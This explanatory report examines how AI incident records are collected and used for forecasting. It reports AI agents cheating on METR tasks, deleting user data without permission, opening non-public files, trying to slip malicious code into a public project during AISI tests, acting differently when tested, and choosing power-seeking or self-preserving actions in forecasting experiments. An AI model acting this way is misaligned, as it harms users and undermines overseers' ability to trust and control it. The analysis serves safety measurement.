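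The OECD monitor produces duplicates partly because it processes news in four-day windows. If one newspaper covers a crash and another covers the lawsuit a month later, the monitor may record two incidents. The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem, because one entry can cover many victims. In the same search, 12 of its entries for 2025 matched, but the model estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of these cases came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's statement on users with suicidal thoughts.

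Editors at the AI Incident Database link reports to incidents by hand. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. The software turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looked for the closest existing incidents. With both the title and the description, it included the right incident in its first three suggestions for 98% of the test reports, compared with 77% with the title alone. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the experiment didn't cover the harder decision of whether a report describes a new incident.

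Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged their 895 posts in three steps. First, they grouped posts with similar wording, which gave 809 groups. They then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, provided the wording was at least slightly similar, which left 690. Finally, they reviewed every group of three or more posts. The second step had merged six separate cases of Claude deleting data by linking groups in a chain, and the review separated them. The final count was 698.

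The researchers call the last step a manual review, although they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it. The review left some doubtful decisions. Five posts about Replit, a coding platform, were counted as five incidents, although two of them are described as later reports of events already in the group. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they could matter to someone comparing products that have only five or six incidents each.

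### Events that arrive late

An event enters the AI Incident Database only after somebody publishes a report and an editor processes it. The database has a page that tracks the delay between the event and the report. The database dates the Yue incident to 23 February 2026 but did not add it until May at the earliest.

Incidents 1471 to 1592 were added between May and July 2026, but only 41 of them, about a third, have incident dates in those months. The rest are older, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that even the figures for past years keep changing. The most recent months will therefore nearly always look safer than they were, and an analyst who compares them with earlier periods may see an improvement that disappears a year later.

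Incidents inside AI companies can remain undisclosed for months, as three cases from 2026 show. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian portal on 18 June, and the government received a report of it twelve weeks later, on 10 September. Google confirmed an incident from a May test of Gemini in September, after press reports. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April.

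A researcher who closed a dataset in early July would probably have found none of these three cases. Most datasets count a case without a report as "no incident", so the three companies would have been recorded as having no incidents that spring. All three labels would have been wrong, even if the researcher had read every available report and coded each one correctly. The dates don't show how much of each delay came before the company knew what had happened and how much came afterwards. The difference matters for shortening the delay, since better monitoring reduces the first part and stricter reporting rules reduce the second.

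A simple precaution is to store the dates on which each incident happened, was first reported and entered the database. An analyst can then reconstruct what the database contained on any past day and see how much later reports added. It also helps to wait before using recent figures. If most reports arrive within six months, the figures for last spring will be more reliable than those for last month.

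### Turning posts into incidents

Misbehaviour by AI agents rarely makes the news unless somebody gets hurt or loses a lot of money. The AI Incident Database's editors put only 11 of the 148 incidents from May to July in their group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those involved criminals using AI as a tool. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience therefore looked for cases on X, where users often post screenshots of what an AI system has done.

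They were interested in *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals (goals that differ from what the system's users or developers want). They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, calling the whole set "scheming-related". They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or alarm and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

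| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts found by the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept by a fast, cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts scored 5 or more out of 9 by Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The researchers instructed Claude to give 0 to any post without a transcript or screenshot, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with ordinary error a less likely explanation, but the evidence could be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. If the researchers had set the cut-off at 6, they would have reported 182 incidents from the same posts.

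To check the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then tested nine language models against the experts' consensus, which was usually the average of their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.77, and also gave the most consistent scores when it repeated the task.

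This is a respectable result, but it doesn't mean that Claude was a better judge than the experts, because an average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's and so easier to agree with. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models, so its agreement on new posts would probably be a little lower. They don't give separate figures for posts about Claude, so the check can't show whether the model was more lenient or harsher towards itself.

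The rarity of high scores is a bigger problem. Claude gave a 5 or more to only about one in 200 of the posts it scored. If it wrongly passed one post in 400, about 450 of the 895 reports would be false. A test on 52 posts, many chosen because they contained the behaviour, is far too small to detect an error rate that low. The researchers report no similar test of the cheaper model, so nobody knows how many genuine cases it threw out.

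Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first model rose by a factor of only 1.7. More talk about scheming in general therefore can't explain the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that agents may have become more inclined to misbehave, but that more people may also have been using them or posting better evidence. Several new agent products came out during those months. The Yue story spread in the final month and may have encouraged other people to post their own stories.

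Many of the incidents could also be mistakes. In one, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. The researchers accept that poor understanding of instructions could explain this and most of the other serious harms they found. The case can still count as an unauthorised action, because nobody gave permission to erase the drive, but it probably shouldn't count as scheming. The same 698 incidents therefore can't serve as the label for forecasts of both.

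The standard databases are little help with such distinctions. The AI Incident Database has fields for the type of harm and the technical cause, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that these fields are optional and that editors fill them in inconsistently. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to pick out relevant incidents and compared its answers on two questions with those of a human panel. The model's answers differed from the panelists' about as much as the panelists' answers differed from one another, but the researchers say the test was too small to prove that the model was as good as the panel.

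### When a verdict changes the measurement

How researchers classify outcomes matters even when they have every log and do not have to wait for reports. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had cheated on some of the tasks. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

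If a model passes a 20-hour task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, recording a failure lowers the estimate of the model's ability, and recording a success raises it. The tester could also leave the task out. Each rule is defensible for some purpose. A company deciding whether to trust the model with real work would count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what the model can achieve by any means might not.

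METR did not consider its June figures robust, and the highest is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Even so, a 24-fold difference from one coding rule is larger than most of the biases in the parole examples. Anyone who fits a forecast to such results needs to know which rule produced them and to use the same rule for every model. Otherwise a new model can seem much better than earlier ones because the testers became more lenient.

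### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps, since companies could no longer choose to withhold incidents. But the main laws, in the European Union, California and New York, cover only certain developers and certain kinds of harm.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
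| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

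High-risk systems under the EU Act include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Models with systemic risk are the most powerful general-purpose ones, roughly what the American laws call frontier models. The high-risk rules would produce reports from the widest range of organisations, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported that the law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026.

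The deadlines generally run from the day a company learns of an incident, so they don't apply to events that nobody detects. The definitions are also narrow. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent's opening of non-public files on a government portal would probably not qualify, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that pointed to a catastrophic risk.

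Most of what companies report will stay confidential. Under the EU Act, reports go to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, depending on the type of system, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's emergency services office must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A summary can show how many incidents companies reported, but unless it includes dates and descriptions, an analyst can't tell which incidents are already in the public databases.

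## Forecasting risky AI behaviour from incident records

When Burgess built his first table, the Illinois prisons already had files on 3,000 men, including those who had stayed out of trouble, and enough time had passed to see who had gone back to prison. Anyone who wants a similar table for AI agents first has to collect records of agents both with and without incidents, and follow them long enough to see how they behave.

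Few people have tried to forecast risky AI behaviour from incident records. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and find that most of it explains single incidents or looks for general patterns. They contrast this with epidemiology, aviation, shipping and cybersecurity, where incident forecasting is established.

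### The steps of a forecast

A forecaster who wants to know how often coding agents delete files without permission first needs to define the behaviour precisely. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. The forecaster might ask, "Each month, in how many of the sessions where a coding agent can change a user's files does it delete something nobody told it to delete?" This excludes agents that only give advice, and deletions that users asked for and then regretted. Ohlin's outcome was simpler to define because every warrant ordered the same thing, a man's return to prison.

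The forecaster must next choose whether to count by run, by deployment (one company's use of an agent) or by model version. Ohlin counted paroles, each of which either ended in a violation or didn't. But an agent can misbehave several times in one run, and a company that uses it every day may have hundreds of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many.

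There are millions of runs to count, but runs of the same model version share that version's faults. A million runs of ten versions therefore provide only ten cases for testing whether a certain kind of training prevents deletions. Ohlin, by comparison, had 4,941 paroles. Model versions also go out of date quickly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They conclude that models based on past losses will always lag behind the technology.

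The third step is to find the exposure, which here means the number of sessions or hours in which an agent could have deleted a file. An incident database contains only failures, whereas parole departments had files on every man they released. If Burgess had received only the files of the 285 Joliet violators, he could have counted how many had no work record, but he could not have worked out whether such men were more likely to violate parole. Developers and the companies that use agents can count sessions from their logs. Outsiders usually have to rely on rougher figures, such as numbers of users or spending.

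To define the label, the forecaster must decide what evidence is enough and when to stop counting. The forecaster might give every model version six months of use and another six months for late reports to arrive, so that older versions don't look worse just because they are older. In Illinois, the case closed when the parole ended, but an AI session has no such end point. A session that looks harmless in December may be found in March to have destroyed somebody's records.

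The predictors have to be facts that someone recorded before the outcome, such as the agent's permissions, the type of task, whether a person approves each action, and how that version did in tests before release. Incident reports are a poor source for these. After an agent deletes data, an engineer may write that it had far more access than it needed, but nobody records the access of the thousands of agents that deleted nothing. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) points out that most schemes for classifying AI incidents have no field for how much the system could do without human approval.

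The forecaster can then fit the score, which should be simple because there are so few cases. If 80 incidents fall evenly into four risk groups, each group has 20, and the expected number in each could be anywhere from about 12 to 31, so using more groups would mostly add noise.

The last step is to test the score on model versions released after the ones it was fitted to, since people will want to use it on new models. Vold split his men at random, but a random split of agent runs would put the same versions in both halves, and the score would look accurate partly because it had been fitted to those versions.

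### When use and reporting both grow

The exposure and the label matter most when both are changing. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents per million hours of use in each of two years.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 4 million |
| True incidents | 100 | 400 |
| Share reported | 5% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 80 |
| Recorded incidents per million hours | 5 | 20 |
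| True incidents per million hours | 100 | 100 |

Recorded incidents rise sixteenfold although the agents behave as before. Dividing by hours of use removes the fourfold increase that comes from wider use. The recorded rate still rises fourfold because people report a larger share of incidents, and even in the second year it is only a fifth of the true rate. A significance test wouldn't help, because chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two recorded rates.

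Incident records can also hide a real improvement in the agents' safety. If the true rate had halved to 50 per million hours in the second year, there would have been 200 incidents and 40 reports, and the recorded rate would still have doubled from 5 to 10 per million hours.

Extrapolating from recorded incidents is even riskier. An analyst who expects another sixteenfold increase will forecast 1,280 recorded incidents for the third year. If use quadrupled again, there would be 1,280 if the share of incidents reported rose to 80%, but only 320 if it stayed at 20%.

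Srivastava and Sah suggest accounting for unreported incidents by giving a range for the true rate, which widens as the unreported share grows. Suppose the analyst believes that people reported between 2% and 10% of incidents in the first year and between 10% and 40% in the second. The true rate would then be between 50 and 250 per million hours in the first year and between 50 and 200 in the second. These ranges are consistent with a large rise, a large fall or no change. Narrowing them requires finding out what share of incidents people report.

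### An index of incidents and use

Trout and colleagues made the most direct attempt to divide recorded incidents by the amount of AI use, to get a rate similar to road deaths per mile driven. No public source has the necessary figures, so they built one index of incidents and another of use, covering 2023 to 2025.

The incident index combines four series: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI systems, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, which include removed content, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines the numbers of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (fragments of words) that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. Trout and colleagues divided each series by its starting value, usually from 2023,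 and averaged the results.

By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. To check whether this result depended on a particular source, the researchers recalculated the ratio after leaving out every possible combination of one or two series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception measured incidents using only the companies' disclosures, and the researchers attribute it partly to missing data for 2023.

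These checks make it unlikely that one odd series produced the result, but they don't rule out a bias that several series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents because journalists lose interest as AI becomes routine. If the share of incidents recorded had fallen from 20% to 4%, the ratio would have fallen by 80% with no change in how the systems behaved.

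The usage figures are also flawed because they rise faster than the opportunities for serious harm. Newer "reasoning" models can process many times more tokens to answer the same question, and Google uses AI in every search. The researchers describe the incident index as the weaker of the two, since it mixes actual harm, attempts that companies stopped and allegations in court.

Only one of their comparisons uses incident and usage data from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by about an eighth. This is a much smaller improvement than 80%, although it covers only one year and OpenAI may have become better at finding violations. Trout and colleagues say that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend, and don't use the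 index to make forecasts.

### Estimating harm without counting reports

Mengesha and colleagues used a different method and also found that harm had grown more slowly than use. They searched incident databases for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, but found only a handful that were usable, so they estimated the totals from other sources.

They multiplied the estimated number of American chatbot users by OpenAI's figure for the share who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then estimated that chatbots had responded badly in 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7, but the rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

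The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues used these tests to estimate that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They applied these figures to every company's chatbots. If ordinary conversations differ from the test conversations, or other chatbots improved more slowly, the true fall could be much smaller.

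To allow for such errors, the researchers assumed that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Under those assumptions, there was a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, a 10% chance that both had risen, and a 32% chance that the figures were too uncertain to classify. They drew no conclusion about cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't report how often they try and fail.

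### A framework with no incident data

In a theoretical analysis, Srivastava and Sah express the expected loss from an automated decision as the product of three terms: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure does harm, and the average loss when it does. The second term depends on how much the system can do before a person steps in.

They give the example of a lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month, with a technical failure in 3% of them. If 85% of those 30 failures take effect, about 25 decisions a month will be harmful. If human reviewers instead catch 85% of the 30, four or five decisions will be harmful. The model is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who left out human review would miss most of the difference in risk.

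The numbers are invented, and Srivastava and Sah leave testing the framework on real incidents to others. They do apply it to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after faulty new software went live. They divide the loss by two assumed values, a maximum of $500 million and 0.9 for automation, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98% each time the firm deployed software. One loss can't support that figure, because the calculation leaves out every update that caused no trouble.

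Their list of the data needed for a proper test is much more careful. It includes more than 500 incidents from several industries, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and a count of the deployments in which the incidents arose. The AI Incident Database already has more than 500 incidents, so the count of deployments is harder to get.

### Forecasting cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because its records are older and fuller, and the law requires many organisations to report serious breaches. In *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast which organisations would have a reported incident in the next 30 days. They used a University of Maryland dataset of more than 15,700 publicly reported incidents since 2014.

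The researchers used two kinds of predictor. The first was news articles and podcasts from the previous nine months about the organisation, its industry and its country, which a language model turned into numbers. The second was signs of poor security visible from outside the organisation, such as misconfigured servers or addresses on public blacklists. They trained their models only on data from before each forecast and tested them on incidents from 2024 and 2025.

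On the ranking test, the news alone scored 71.4%, the security data 77.5% and the two together 81.3%. Forecasts for the following year scored 78.6% with both kinds of data. This is about as good as the 79% for Burgess's Joliet table, and more impressive because Burgess tested his table on the same men he had used to build it.

The dataset often gave the date of a news article instead of the date of the attack. Fesenko and colleagues used a second database to correct 4,700 dates, typically by 25 days, which is a large error in a 30-day forecast. In a check of 48 records, the share with the right date rose from 77% to 92%. A date that is still too late can make a forecast look better than it is, because the articles used as predictors may already describe the attack.

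The researchers acknowledge that many organisations don't report attacks, but argue that this shouldn't distort their comparison between methods because it affects every method equally. It may affect the news-based model differently. Journalists write more about prominent organisations and are probably more likely to find out when one is attacked, so the model may partly have learned which organisations get press coverage. This would be a form of criterion contamination, and it would affect the security data less.

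The study also can't show how likely an attack is. Of its 16,954 cases, 42% had an incident, but that share depends on how many organisations without one the researchers chose to include. The score can rank organisations by risk, but it would need adjusting to the real frequency of attacks before an insurer could use it to set a price.

### Controlled tests as an audit

Researchers can find out what incident records miss by watching agents under controlled conditions and counting everything they do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this by accident in July 2026. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

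AISI asked the agents to solve cybersecurity challenges and deliberately gave them internet access. It found that the agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Scientific American reports that the runs involved seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

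Unlike an incident database, these results include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, and if the runs were independent, the underlying rate would probably be between 4% and 14%. But they may not have been independent, because they shared the same few challenges and some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could use, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

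This rate comes from a particular test, and it would be wrong to apply it to the agents that customers use. The challenges required hacking skills, which most customers' tasks don't. AISI had also turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block misuse. In a post about separate incidents in tests of its own models, Anthropic explains that cybersecurity tests normally run without the safeguards in its released models.

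Models may also behave differently in a test. In the incidents Anthropic describes, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. AISI says, in a passage of its technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. A model that treats everything as a simulation may take risks it wouldn't take in ordinary use, while another might behave better because it detects a test. The 8% could therefore be too high or too low, even for the same task with the same safeguards.

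The AISI runs are more useful as a check on other records. A researcher could estimate how many of the ten runs would have reached a public database if AISI had not disclosed them. Probably few would have, because the attempts failed, and someone who rejects bad code from a stranger may never learn that an AI agent wrote it. But with a sample of only ten, the reporting rate for incidents like these could be as high as about 30% even if nobody outside AISI would have reported any of them.

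A planned audit could do better than incident records. Testers could draw a random sample of the tasks that customers give to agents, run them with the normal safeguards on, and check every action. They could repeat this with each new version, so that a change in the rate couldn't come from a change in reporting. But serious incidents are rare. At 100 incidents per million agent-hours, testers would need about 30,000 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

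### Forecasts from sampled outputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast unwanted behaviour from tests in which none occurs. A language model's answers vary at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. For each request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are near zero, but the researchers use the highest ones to forecast what will happen when the model receives many more requests.

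Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows the rule

−log *Q*(*n*) = *cn*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants. They estimate both from the ten riskiest requests in the test, then use the rule to forecast the riskiest request in a much larger set.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has at least a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest has a 1% (10⁻²) chance. As the number of requests rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −3 to −2. Under the rule, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should have about a 4.6% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 13% chance.

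Small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance of getting at least one.

The researchers first tested the method on requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they can falsely reassure a developer.

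They also studied behaviour more relevant to forecasting agent incidents. They wrote questions in which a model had to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. They then used 100,000 versions of the instructions that tell the model what kind of assistant to be. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points.

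This method avoids the reporting problem because the researchers examine the model's outputs directly. They still needed a label, and for the dangerous substances they mostly used the probability of one specific answer or keyword. This probability is only a proxy for useful instructions, because a model can give the same information in other words.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test requests came from the same source as the later ones. Their "deployment" was a larger batch of requests, at most a thousand times the size of the test, written by another model. Real users may ask for different things, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in more open situations. An agent's long series of actions would be harder to sample, and one early mistake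 can change the actions that follow.

### What incident records are good for

Incident records are still worth using, partly because they contain behaviours nobody thought to test for. Few testers would have checked whether a model would pretend to be a more capable one for seven hours, as a model in the *Scheming in the wild* collection did. Once someone has reported such a case, testers can recreate the situation and measure how often the behaviour occurs.

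Incident records also establish a minimum incident rate. If investigators confirm 80 separate incidents in 4 million hours of use, the rate was at least 20 per million hours, however many went unreported. For some purposes, the report itself is the outcome that matters. An insurer pays for the claims it receives, and a support team has to answer the complaints customers send, so both can sensibly forecast from past reports.

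Comparisons can also work when both groups report incidents at the same rate. Suppose a company randomly gives half its users an agent that asks for confirmation before deleting files. If users in both halves report 20% of wrongful deletions, half as many reports means half as many wrongful deletions. Mengesha and colleagues rely on a similar argument when they compare one year with the next, but reporting habits have more time to change over a year.

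Comparing developers is much harder because they differ in how closely they monitor their systems and how much they disclose. In a hypothetical case, two developers' agents each run for a million hours.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 50 | 200 |
| Share recorded | 40% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 10 |

A developer can have a quarter as many incidents as another but twice as many on record if it records a larger share of them. Trout and colleagues warn of this bias in their own index, since companies that invest more in detection find more violations. Automatic monitoring doesn't remove the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents. A developer's record therefore also depends on how easily customers can complain.

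A public ranking based on these records would give Developer A a reason to look less carefully for incidents or to publish fewer of them. It could also lead others to scrutinise Developer A more closely and find still more of its incidents.

Even the AISI results don't make a fair ranking, although one institute ran all the tests. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, but its rate depends on how many of the 122 runs used it. The rate would be about half if AISI had divided the runs evenly among the seven models, and 15% if Mythos 5 had been used in 60 of them. A model that attacks strangers in a hacking challenge also isn't necessarily the one most likely to delete a customer's files. To rank developers on the risk of deleting files, testers would have to give every developer's agent the same file-handling tasks, permissions and number of runs, and check all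 the results in the same way.
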